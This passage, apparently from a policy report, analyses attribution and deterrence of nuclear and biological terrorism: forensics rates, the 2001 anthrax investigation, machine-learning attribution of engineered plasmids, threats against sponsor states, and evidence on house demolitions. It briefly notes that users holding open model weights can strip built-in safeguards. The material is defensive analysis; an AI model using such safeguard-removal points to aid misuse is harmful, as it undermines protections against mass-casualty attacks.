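These rates cover only tracing an attack to a group. Lieber and Press argued separately that the group could be traced to its sponsor because there would be few suspects. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors. A government whose survival depended on secrecy would also want a partner it had worked with for years, and intelligence agencies already know about relationships like that. In 2013 Lieber and Press could name only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. There are probably more now. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017, and by the middle of 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

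The chance of identifying a sponsor is the chance of naming the group multiplied by the chance of then tracing the group to its sponsor. If investigators named the group 97 percent of the time, and then found its sponsor 70 percent of the time, they would identify the sponsor in 68 percent of cases. That would be more than enough to deter a sponsor with the payoffs used earlier for the expected-cost inequality, which were a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and an even chance of punishment. But the 70 percent is invented, and the historical record offers no good way to estimate the real figure.

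The 97 percent figure also comes from only 37 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent even if future attacks resembled past ones. Some official attributions are wrong, at least at first. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA, but within days the police were arresting Islamists.

A larger difficulty is that conventional terrorists often claim credit for their attacks, whereas a state that armed a terrorist group would insist on silence. The attribution rate for unclaimed attacks is therefore the one that matters. A reader of Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears*, an online summary of the article, asked how many of the attributions came from such claims. Press had already pointed out in the same discussion that the United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001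 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them, but one case doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that 60 of every 100 groups that killed more than 100 people truthfully claimed the attack. The 73 percent rate would then mean that investigators had traced only 13 of the other 40, or about a third. Claims would make less difference to the figure for the United States and its allies. Even if 30 of those 37 attackers had confessed, investigators would have found six of the remaining seven.

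The sample also includes no nuclear attacks. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found Lieber and Press persuasive overall and agreed that a nuclear attack would probably be easier to trace because so few sources could supply the material. But she noted that this assumes the material came from a state and not from an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the material was much more likely to be stolen than deliberately given away, because the world stock of highly enriched uranium is about 1.39 million kilograms. If it was stolen, investigators would have no sponsor to find, though the thief may have left traces at the site.

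This gives a government little reason to think it could arm terrorists and stay hidden. The group would probably be found out, and its known patrons would come under suspicion at once. The evidence is much weaker for thieves and for attacks outside the United States and its allies.

Lieber and Press also complained that officials who lament the gaps in nuclear forensics make an anonymous attack look easier than it is. The National Academies described many of these gaps in public, but also recommended publicising large exercises so that potential attackers would know what investigators can do. Publishing the weaknesses may reduce deterrence somewhat, but Congress seems unlikely to pay to fix them otherwise.

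### The anthrax letters

When a disease breaks out, investigators may not know whether there has been an attack. People fall ill days after being infected, perhaps in another country, and the same pathogen may occur in nature or have escaped from a laboratory. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, warn that outbreaks of unclear origin can lead to speculation about a deliberate attack, particularly in war zones. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) advises against treating genetic data alone as proof of either an accident or an attack, and recommends combining it with evidence from epidemiology, laboratories and intelligence.

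The best-known investigation of a biological attack concerned letters containing anthrax spores, which someone posted to American news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators began with an unusual advantage, because notes inside the letters made the attack plain. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which a number of laboratories used for research.

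Finding the source of the anthrax in the 2001 letters took years. Some of the bacteria grew into unusual-looking colonies, and scientists found mutations that explained their appearance. The FBI gathered more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four of these mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland.

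More than a hundred people had had access to material from the flask, so investigators couldn't identify the culprit through genetics alone. They turned to laboratory records, emails and interviews. They had already spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then they suspected Bruce Ivins, the scientist who looked after the flask. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department named Ivins as the sole culprit without a trial and closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the letters.

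A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask in Maryland but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee also found that the spores had not come straight from the flask, so someone must have grown a further batch. Its conclusion leaves open whether Ivins was guilty, since the FBI's case rested on much more than genetics.

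This was a favourable case in some ways. The strain was one that laboratories kept and catalogued, and most of the relevant laboratories were in the United States, where the FBI could demand samples. A hostile state would not hand over samples from a secret laboratory. Even with these advantages, identifying a suspect took about seven years, which is a long time for a government to wait before retaliating and for an attacker to keep whatever he gained.

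### Tracing engineered organisms

An engineered organism may carry more information about its source than a natural one. Lewis and colleagues (2020) explain in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* that a genetic engineer can usually reach the same result in many ways, and that the engineer's choices reflect training, habits and available materials, and together form a signature. Genetic engineering attribution trains a machine-learning model on thousands of DNA sequences from known laboratories to recognize which patterns go with which laboratory. The model then ranks the likely sources of a sequence it has not seen before.

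Researchers have mostly tested this on plasmids, small loops of DNA that engineers use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a repository where scientists deposit plasmids for others to use, supplies tens of thousands of examples labeled with the laboratory's name. In 2018 the best program identified the right laboratory 48 percent of the time. Alley and colleagues raised this to 70 percent in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020).

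A public competition later in 2020 produced even better results. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how 299 teams competed to identify the sources of plasmids from a set of almost 82,000. The possible answers were 1,313 laboratories and a single category for all laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids. The winning program's first guess was right 81.9 percent of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right answer 94.9 percent of the time. Averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners raised the accuracy of the first guess to 83.1 percent.

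Investigators also need to clear innocent laboratories. The winning program's top 11 candidates included the right one 95 percent of the time. Even the combined program needed a list of 177 to reach 99 percent, which is too many to investigate quickly but still rules out most of the field. The programs' probability estimates were less useful. For three of the four prizewinners, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A government weighing a genetic match against other intelligence could not assume that a program reporting 90 percent confidence would be right 90 percent of the time.

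It would also want to know why the program had chosen a particular laboratory. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that identifies the stretches of DNA behind each prediction, so that an expert can check them. The system named the right laboratory 76 percent of the time, somewhat less often than the competition winner. A court or a sceptical ally may still prefer it, because an opaque program might pick a laboratory because of a sequence that looks distinctive but is really a common contaminant.

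*PlasmidGPT* (2026), a language model trained on 153,208 plasmids from Addgene, achieved the best results so far at predicting the laboratory of origin. The plasmid competition included only engineered sequences, so it did not address whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or engineered. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took on that question in a contest from March to July 2026. It awarded $180,000 in prizes for tools that search large genetic and environmental datasets for signs of a pathogen's origin, according to its *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026).

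The main obstacle is too little data. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) points out that few genomes of engineered pathogens are public, so programs trained on plasmids would have limited accuracy on a real weapon. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from Addgene, and secret ones will never contribute. Nuclear forensics also lacks reference samples, but the problem is worse in biology because there are thousands of biological laboratories and only a handful of places that make bomb material.

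If there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker's laboratory is in the training data, and the program is as accurate on pathogens as the winner was on plasmids, its first guess would name the right laboratory only about 25 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.82). In most of the remaining cases it would give no name or name someone innocent. Guessing the country may be more realistic, because a secret laboratory probably shares some habits with registered ones nearby. Alley and colleagues' methods could identify a plasmid's country of origin with over 75 percent accuracy across 33 countries. That might be enough to help an intelligence agency decide where to look, but not to justify a reprisal.

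An attacker who used a natural strain would leave no engineering choices to analyse. Investigators could still compare the strain with laboratory collections, as the FBI did with the Ames strain, but they would be unlikely to find a match if the attacker had collected it from the wild. They might also mistake the attack for a natural outbreak and never look for a culprit. However, the attacker would be limited to the traits found in natural strains.

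A new design is better evidence that somebody made the pathogen on purpose, and it narrows the suspects to people with the necessary skill and equipment. But it may resemble nothing in the reference data, and some methods of engineering leave no detectable trace. If the designer left many of the choices to an AI model, investigators might learn more from the design about the model than about the person who used it.

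One way to help trace an attack is to watermark the DNA sequences that AI models generate. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) tests a way to embed a hidden statistical pattern in sequences as a model generates them, so that someone with the right key can detect it later. According to the paper, a detected watermark is statistical evidence, not proof of biological origin. Its experiments did not test whether an adversary could recover the key. At best, a watermark would identify the model, and investigators would then need the developer's records to find the user.

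After a biological attack, the chance of identifying the attacker probably depends less on the pathogen than on what he ordered, where he travelled and whom he told.

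## Punishing the states that supply or shelter attackers

In June 2002 President George W. Bush told cadets at West Point that deterrence "means nothing" against terrorist networks with no country to defend, and that dictators might secretly give them weapons of mass destruction. Expanded deterrence is meant to address this problem by threatening to punish a state if others use its materials, support or territory in an attack. The reasoning is that the state has plenty to lose even if the attackers do not.

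### From West Point to "fully accountable"

Michael Levi, a physicist then at the Brookings Institution, answered Bush in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought Bush's argument depended almost entirely on the word "secretly". Terrorists cannot make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they have to get it from a state. If the United States could trace the material after an explosion, a government that armed terrorists would face the same retaliation as one that fired a missile.

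Levi wanted to threaten punishment for the attack rather than for the transfer. A shipment small enough to carry is very hard to detect. Even if American intelligence detected one, North Korea might expect Washington to hold back because of the thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul. But few people would doubt America's will to respond after a nuclear explosion in an American city.

Robert Gallucci, a former diplomat who negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, made a similar proposal in the Harvard International Review in 2005, which he called "expanded deterrence". His proposal also covered states that let material leak through carelessness. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, an article that went to press at about the same time, called this a "negligence doctrine". If nobody can deter the terrorists, the idea is to threaten the state whose poor security made their attack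 possible.

Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed a much broader version in a 2008 Hoover Institution essay. He would have threatened any government, organisation or person whose material support, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible, including financiers, passport forgers and people who hide terrorists. Penalties would range from confiscation of property to military action. He reserved the threat for catastrophic attacks because only their scale could justify it.

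The US government adopted part of this. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state, organisation or individual that helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016), a Wilson Center study, recounts that the Obama administration repeated the warning in 2010 and listed financing, expertise and safe haven among the forms of help. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was the most explicit, classing a terrorist nuclear attack as an "extreme circumstance" in which the United States could consider "the ultimate form of retaliation".

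More recent wording is milder. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued under the Biden administration, warns that a North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime, whereas for transfers of nuclear technology, material or expertise it says the United States would hold the regime "responsible". A March 2023 White House fact sheet, *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction*, promises to "disrupt and hold accountable" those who support non-state actors seeking such weapons. This appears to be the latest official wording aimed specifically at suppliers.

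The counterterrorism strategy President Trump signed in May 2026 calls keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists a "no-fail mission", according to HSToday's *White House Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy*. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* quotes its warning about groups "often secretly supported by governments". But the threat to state sponsors that Lawfare quotes from the strategy concerns violent political groups and plots against Americans, not the supply of such weapons.

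None of these warnings commits the United States to a particular response. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, recommended this sort of ambiguity because nobody could be sure of tracing an attack. Colby also wanted to leave the response open, but he wanted the whole world to know who would be liable and complained that silence had followed Hadley's speech. He now runs policy at the department that issued the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which does not mention nuclear proliferation, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) pointed out.

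### What the argument needs

The five premises of retaliation now apply to the supplier instead of the attacker. The last premise, that the threatener survives the attack, is easy to meet because one terrorist bomb would not disable American forces.

Expanded deterrence also assumes that the attackers depend on the state for something they could not get elsewhere, and that the government controls that thing well enough to withhold it.

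Terrorists depend on states for nuclear weapons more than for any other mass-casualty capability. Litwak describes three ways for them to get a bomb: a government gives or sells them one, they steal one, or they build one from illicitly obtained material. All three require a state's help or carelessness. According to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian technology in the 1990s, and failed each time.

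Some Cold War evidence also suggests that states do not think they could get away with a secret nuclear attack. In the 1950s and 1960s, American intelligence analysts considered whether the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a bomb into the United States. The CIA never thought it likely, and Litwak found no sign that either government had seriously considered it. However, those governments would have used their own agents, whereas terrorists are harder to control but easier to disown.

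### North Korea, Pakistan and Russia

Litwak named Pakistan, Russia and North Korea as the most likely sources of a terrorist bomb. Levi had already compared the same three countries and thought the United States should treat each differently.

A deliberate sale by North Korea fits the theory best. The government controls its weapons, and its leaders want to stay in power. The government also has a motive to sell. In 2003 it threatened to sell plutonium to the highest bidder, and Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, said it would sell anything to anybody with the cash.

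Levi thought in 2004 that the United States would have little to lose by retaliating against North Korea. That is no longer true, because North Korea has since tested missiles that appear able to reach American cities. Litwak proposes threatening to end the regime by non-nuclear means, but a government facing overthrow would have little reason to hold back its nuclear weapons.

Even a doubtful threat may be enough, though, because a sale would bring the regime far less than it could lose. Suppose the regime values the sale at 5 and would count its own destruction as a loss of 1,000. If there is a 50 percent chance that the buyers use the weapon and a 70 percent chance that investigators then trace it, the regime should refuse to sell if it sees more than about a 1.4 percent chance that the United States would retaliate by destroying it (5 / (0.5 × 0.7 × 1,000) ≈ 0.014).

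The threat seems less effective against smaller transfers. North Korea helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007, almost a year after Bush's warning. American officials publicly described North Korea's role in April 2008, but that October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, hoping to save a disarmament deal. Although North Korea had supplied a reactor rather than a bomb, and to a state rather than a terrorist group, it may have concluded that the threat to hold it "fully accountable" meant very little unless there was an actual attack.

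Levi considered Pakistan the hardest case. Few American policymakers were confident that its arsenal was secure, and after A.Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology they might not know whether a missing weapon had been stolen or given away. An officer might also hand one over without orders. Levi wanted the US government to decide in advance whether it would hold Pakistan responsible for a theft. If so, he thought it should tell Pakistan's leaders clearly but privately, and offer to help them guard the arsenal.

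The offer of help may matter more than the threat. Suppose a government could spend 2 on better security to cut the chance of a theft that leads to an attack from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If it expects a 50 percent chance of a punishment equivalent to a loss of 100 after such an attack, the better security saves it only 0.008 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.4. The punishment would have to exceed 500 for the threat alone to make the spending worthwhile, and such a severe punishment for carelessness would be hard to believe in or justify. With the original threat in place, a foreign grant of 1.7 would make the spending worthwhile by cutting the government's own cost to 0.3.

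Grants to secure nuclear material can be cheap. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* reports that it cost about $7.5 million to remove one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from Yugoslavia and make it unusable in weapons. A government like Pakistan's also has its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from jihadists, who might use them against it.

Threatening to punish careless governments may discourage them from reporting thefts. Suppose a government finds that some material is missing. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will use the material. If it reports the theft, the chance falls to 10 percent, but everyone will know where the material came from. If the material is used and traced to the government, there is a 50 percent chance of a punishment equivalent to a loss of 100. Reporting therefore adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. If investigators would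 have a 30 percent chance of tracing the material without a report, silence adds only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 3, so the threat is a reason to keep quiet. If they would have a 70 percent chance, silence adds 7 and the threat is a reason to report. The threat is therefore most likely to discourage reporting where forensics is weak. Promising not to punish governments that report thefts promptly would encourage reporting in both cases, if governments believed the promise.

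Threats can also make it harder to help a government guard its weapons. Litwak noted that Pakistani officials feared an American raid to seize their arsenal. If they expect one, they will not want to show American experts where the weapons are.

Russia is the clearest case against automatic retaliation. Levi thought it would be unwise to attack Russia if terrorists used material stolen there, because Russia might retaliate with nuclear weapons and the attack would do little to secure the rest of its stocks. He compared such a theft to an accidental Russian missile launch, which he thought no sensible government would answer with force. He proposed paying for better security in Russia instead. But Russia ended that cooperation in the 2010s, so the United States now has little access and no believable threat. Relations are much worse than in 2004, when Levi called a deliberate Russian transfer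 inconceivable, but a war with Russia would be no less dangerous.

### Negligence and innocent citizens

Levi thought retaliating against a state for a theft was morally acceptable, even where it would be unwise. A country that chooses to build nuclear weapons accepts responsibility for controlling them. Cold War threats made little distinction between a deliberate launch and an accidental one.

This argument is convincing about governments but much less so about their citizens. North Koreans have no say in how their rulers guard plutonium, and many would die in a war to remove them. Levi's comparison with the Cold War doesn't settle the matter, because people who think it was wrong to threaten Soviet civilians can reject both policies. Colby denied that he was proposing collective punishment. Some of the penalties he proposed, such as arresting officials or seizing their property, would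 mostly spare the public, but a nuclear-armed government has the least reason to fear these.

Supporters of punishing negligent states often appeal to domestic law. Colby pointed out that American courts can hold hosts liable for their guests' drunk driving, and that medieval English communities were held responsible for robberies they had failed to prevent. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* compares a careless state to someone who lends a gun to a child. These comparisons support making a negligent state pay compensation, but not going to war with it, since the law usually treats carelessness much more leniently than murder. The gun comparison also doesn't fit a state whose weapons were stolen, because that state didn't lend them to anyone.

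Governments also need to know how much security is enough. Colby would punish only gross negligence, and admitted that a formal policy would have to define that term. The International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations for guarding nuclear material could provide a standard. A state that met them would know it was safe from retaliation, and would have a reason to let inspectors check.

### Sheltering terrorists and using proxies

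A state can also help terrorists by giving them somewhere to live and train. Before September 2001, the United States repeatedly warned the Taliban government in Afghanistan that it would hold them responsible for attacks by al-Qaeda, which they sheltered. The Taliban did not expel the group, and they lost power within months of the September 11 attacks. They may not have believed the warnings, since the United States had responded to al-Qaeda's bombing of two US embassies in 1998 with only brief cruise missile strikes. They also relied on al-Qaeda for money and fighters.

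Pakistan seems to have taken American threats more seriously. Colby cites a report that after the 2001 attacks Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, threatened to bomb the country "back to the Stone Age", though Armitage denied using those words. Pakistan quickly agreed to help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Yet Osama bin Laden was living in a Pakistani garrison town when American troops killed him in 2011, and some Taliban leaders had also found refuge there in Pakistan. A government under threat may do just enough to avoid punishment, particularly when outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is complicit or incompetent.

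A proxy is a group that a state backs but does not fully control. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the agent (the proxy) has aims of its own and knows things the principal (the state) doesn't. The National Academies describe three ways for a state to manage a proxy: knowingly ignoring its activities, funding it in return for services, or taking command of it. Closer control makes the group more useful but the state's role harder to deny. Even close ties can break down. In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that Russia had trained and sponsored, mutinied and marched towards Moscow.

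A state that gave a proxy a nuclear weapon could not be sure when or where the group would use it, but could expect to be blamed. This lack of control probably makes expanded deterrence more effective for nuclear weapons. The National Academies think the risk of discovery would largely deter states from using proxies in this way.

The problem is worse when a proxy gets a weapon without its sponsor's help. The sponsor can say the group acted alone, which may be true. If the threatener accepts this excuse, every sponsor will use it. Rejecting it gives sponsors a strong reason to restrain or drop their proxies, but some will be punished for attacks they neither ordered nor knew about.

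Sponsors must also believe that they will be safe if they comply. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, and Litwak thought a tacit American promise not to overthrow him was crucial to the deal. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. More recently, according to the Modern War Institute, the Trump administration used Iran's status as a state sponsor of terrorism to justify strikes on its nuclear programme, although nobody has shown that Iran gave nuclear material to terrorists.

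### Biological weapons and AI

Expanded deterrence works less well for biological weapons because attackers may not need anything from a state. The White House's *National Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Terrorism* (2018) says that terrorists have to acquire nuclear material but can produce chemical and biological weapons themselves, with varying degrees of difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo never got a nuclear weapon, but it made its own sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The strategy also warns that advances in biotechnology could in theory allow one person in a laboratory to engineer a catastrophic pathogen.

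Smallpox is an exception, because only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus, so an outbreak would put both governments under suspicion. Most other dangerous pathogens are far more widespread, and no government could supervise every laboratory as closely as it guards a few stores of plutonium. A country that proposed a strict rule against negligence might also be found at fault under it. The United States would have been, because the FBI traced the anthrax letters of 2001 to a flask in a US Army laboratory.

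Threats against states that shelter terrorists can still help against biological weapons, since a group needs somewhere to work. The 2018 strategy also threatened individuals who assist terrorists, such as financiers, smugglers and insiders at sensitive facilities, some of whom act out of greed. Neither threat would do much to deter a scientist working alone in a country whose government did not know about his work.

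When an attacker uses AI, the supplier may be a company that has sold the same model to millions of people, and it may well be in the country making the threat. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a user can download them and run the model without further contact with the developer or its government. Threatening that government after an attack would not take the model away from anyone else.

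Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore treat states and "rogue actors" differently. They would deter rival states from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but they would deal with terrorists and small pariah states mainly by restricting their access to AI. They propose three kinds of restriction:

- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors, much as they control uranium.
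- **Model weights.** Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft.
- **Safeguards.** AI companies would detect and block malicious use, as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

This is deterrence by denial when it discourages people from trying, and prevention when it stops those who try anyway. It does not require identifying the attacker, and it can work against people who do not fear punishment.

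Its weak point is that a stolen AI model is much harder to contain than stolen uranium. Police can end the danger from a stolen kilogram of uranium by recovering it, but a thief who has a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes. Controls on chips would mostly hinder people who want to train an advanced model, because running a finished one takes far less computing power. Safeguards on a company's own service do not protect a copy run elsewhere, and users who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards built into it. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that openly available models increase the risk of misuse.

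## Attackers who accept death or have nothing to lose

Retaliation also depends on the third premise, that the culprit values something the threatener can reach. Most large attacks involve people who plan to go on living, even when the attacker is a suicide bomber, for whom this premise seems to fail completely.

### Threatening the parts of a network

In 2002 Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation published *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, which treated al-Qaeda as a system of people with different motives, including leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, foot soldiers, preachers and sympathetic communities. They thought a government might fail to deter a particular leader but still deter a rich donor who lived comfortably and gave in secret.

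The person who carries the bomb may expect to die, but the leader who sent him usually doesn't. A technician such as a chemist has a career to lose, and may have joined for the money or become involved gradually. A community that shelters the group could lose aid, trade or peace, though a threat against a whole community mostly threatens people who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose an attack needs a bomber, a financier, a technician and a supplier. Nothing would deter the bomber, but threats give each of the other three a 40 percent chance of backing out. The chance that none of the three backs out is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If the plot's leader has a second candidate for each of these three jobs, the chance of filling each one rises to 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and the chance that the plot goes ahead rises to 59 percent. Threats against helpers should therefore work best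 where the necessary skills are rare, as they are for nuclear weapons.

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that a government can threaten a cause to deter even people who would die for it. Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which wanted self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The United States could support the group's peace talks with the Philippine government, or it could list the group as a terrorist organisation and help the army fight it. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this gave the group a strong reason to keep its distance from al-Qaeda's allies in the region. The group signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders went on to run an autonomous regional government.

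This kind of threat works only if the group can get some of what it wants by holding back. A government that has already decided to destroy a group has little left to threaten it with. Governments also have little to offer a group that wants to end the existing world.

The National Academies came to a similar view of nuclear terrorism in 2024. They thought deterrence could work on many groups, because leaders would presumably want to survive even if their bombers didn't want to, and because using a nuclear weapon could ruin a group's reputation. They were much less hopeful about millenarian groups, which believe that a cataclysm will cleanse or transform society. Some of these groups want retaliation because it might start a wider war. They include religious groups that expect a saviour and secular ones such as Atomwaffen, an American neo-Nazi group whose members hoped to start a race war.

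This was the committee's judgement rather than a finding from data, and its own examples don't fit the distinction neatly. It counted al-Qaeda as millenarian, yet Osama bin Laden spent almost ten years hiding from American troops. A leader can want a worldwide catastrophe and still want to stay safe himself. The committee also noted that groups without a state sponsor, which are harder to deter, are less likely to get nuclear material, though this is less reassuring for biological weapons.

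### House demolitions in the second intifada

The best data on whether threats deter people who intend to die come from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005. The Israeli army demolished the homes of suicide bombers and of other people it linked to attacks. Officials hoped that people who did not fear death would still not want to leave their families homeless.

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) tested whether this worked. It used records from the human rights group B'Tselem of all 628 of these "punitive" demolitions, and Israeli security reports on where each of 150 suicide attackers had lived. It counted the demolitions and attackers in 16 districts for each of 63 months. It then used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, to test whether more demolitions in a district one month were followed by fewer attackers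 from it the next.

The researchers measured changes within each district and allowed for differences between years. A simple comparison between districts would make the policy look harmful, because the most violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions. Each extra demolition was associated with about 6 percent fewer attackers from the district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was associated with 11.7 percent fewer.

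The effect faded after the first month and did not reach neighbouring districts. This is odd for a deterrent, because the same policy applied in those districts and potential bombers there had as much reason to expect a demolition. Benmelech and colleagues suggested that attackers might be short-sighted, or that the daily humiliation of seeing a ruined house made people passive.

They found the opposite pattern after "precautionary" demolitions, in which the army cleared houses because of their location rather than anything the residents had done. Most of these houses were in Gaza, many along the border with Egypt. An increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 percent more attackers from the district. The evidence is limited because the data cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide attackers in all, and the result is statistically significant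 only if the analysis leaves out Rafah, the town where about half of the demolitions took place.

Research on public opinion gives the finding some support. *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2023) found that punitive demolitions had no clear effect on Palestinians' political views. Precautionary demolitions made people in the same district more radical, according to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire*.

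*No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing* (Fallah, 2023, Defence and Peace Economics) reanalysed the same data and disputed the finding that punitive demolitions reduce suicide attacks. Fallah argued that controlling for differences between years is not enough, because the conflict changed from month to month. In the spring of 2002 the Israeli army moved into the main West Bank cities. Arrests rose from an average of 180 a month beforehand to 485 a month afterwards. Demolitions rose from 7 in June to 54 in December, and suicide attacks fell. An analysis that controls only for the year could attribute to the demolitions a fall in attacks that the invasion caused.

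When Fallah allowed for differences between months, the estimated effect shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. He concluded that the demolitions had no deterrent effect, but his figures do not show that. In the working-paper version, the 95 percent confidence interval for two extra demolitions runs from about 17 percent fewer attackers to 11 percent more. That range includes both zero and the original estimate of 11.7 percent fewer. The data cover only 150 attackers, which may be too few to tell whether the demolitions deterred anyone.

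Arrests were associated with better results in Fallah's analysis. From May 2002 onwards, ten more arrests in a district were followed by roughly 15 to 19 percent fewer attackers the next month, but this effect does not appear in data for the whole uprising. Any reduction may have come from detaining potential attackers rather than deterring them.

Even if the original estimate is right, the benefit was small. The average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month, so a 6 percent cut prevents about 0.009 of an attacker. Preventing one attack would take around 114 demolitions. The average house had six or seven residents, so about 740 people would lose their homes. In Nablus, the district with the most attackers, it would take about 25 demolitions, and about 165 people would lose their homes. The attacks killed three or four people each on average.

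### Collective punishment

Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and critics say house demolitions do this. Nearly half of the suspects were already dead when the army destroyed their homes, and about a third were in prison, so the punishment fell on their relatives.

Israel's Supreme Court has replied that the purpose of the demolitions is to deter, not to punish. It also treats deterrence as a military necessity, for which the convention allows an occupying army to destroy property. A late 2014 article in The New Republic pointed out that almost all punishment is meant to deter, so this purpose cannot exempt a policy from the ban. The article also rejected the comparison with civilians whom an army harms by accident while attacking a military target, because the army does not want that harm, whereas a demolition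 works only if the family suffers.

Another defence of demolishing homes is that some families encourage an attack or fail to report one they could have stopped. But Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, told the magazine that a commander can demolish a home without finding that the family was complicit, even if the parents opposed what their son did. Defenders also note that Palestinian organisations and foreign supporters paid the families of dead attackers, so a demolition partly offset the payment, but confiscating the money would also do that without making anyone homeless.

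The most practical argument for demolitions is that fear of them led some families to turn in relatives who were planning attacks. Shaul Shay, a former deputy head of Israel's National Security Council, told The New Republic that he knew of several cases. But he quoted such families as saying "better that my son is in jail than in the grave", which would be a reason to call the police even if their home were not at risk. A believable promise to arrest the son instead of killing him might have led as many families to come forward.

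Politicians and judges have drawn stronger conclusions from the evidence than it supports. When the army stopped the demolitions in 2005 on a committee's advice, newspapers reported that a military study had found them ineffective. The general who led the committee later said that it had made no such finding and had acted partly for moral reasons and to protect Israel's image. Israel resumed the policy in 2014, and its Supreme Court rejected a challenge that year, relying partly on an early draft of the study by Benmelech and his co-authors. The co-authors disagreed about what their results implied, with Berrebi favouring careful use of demolitions and Klor thinking the effect too small and short-lived to justify them.

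Someone might accept the injustice if the attack would kill 100,000 people instead of four. But the threat is no more likely to work against a larger attack, and it may make things worse. Fallah cites a study of 101 suicide attacks in which revenge was the main motive for 71 of the bombers, many of whom wanted to avenge relatives or friends. Such people clearly care about their families, so a threat to the family could deter them, or it could give them another reason for revenge.

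### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had apocalyptic aims but also a great deal to lose. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Its recruits included chemists and doctors, and most estimates put its wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it.

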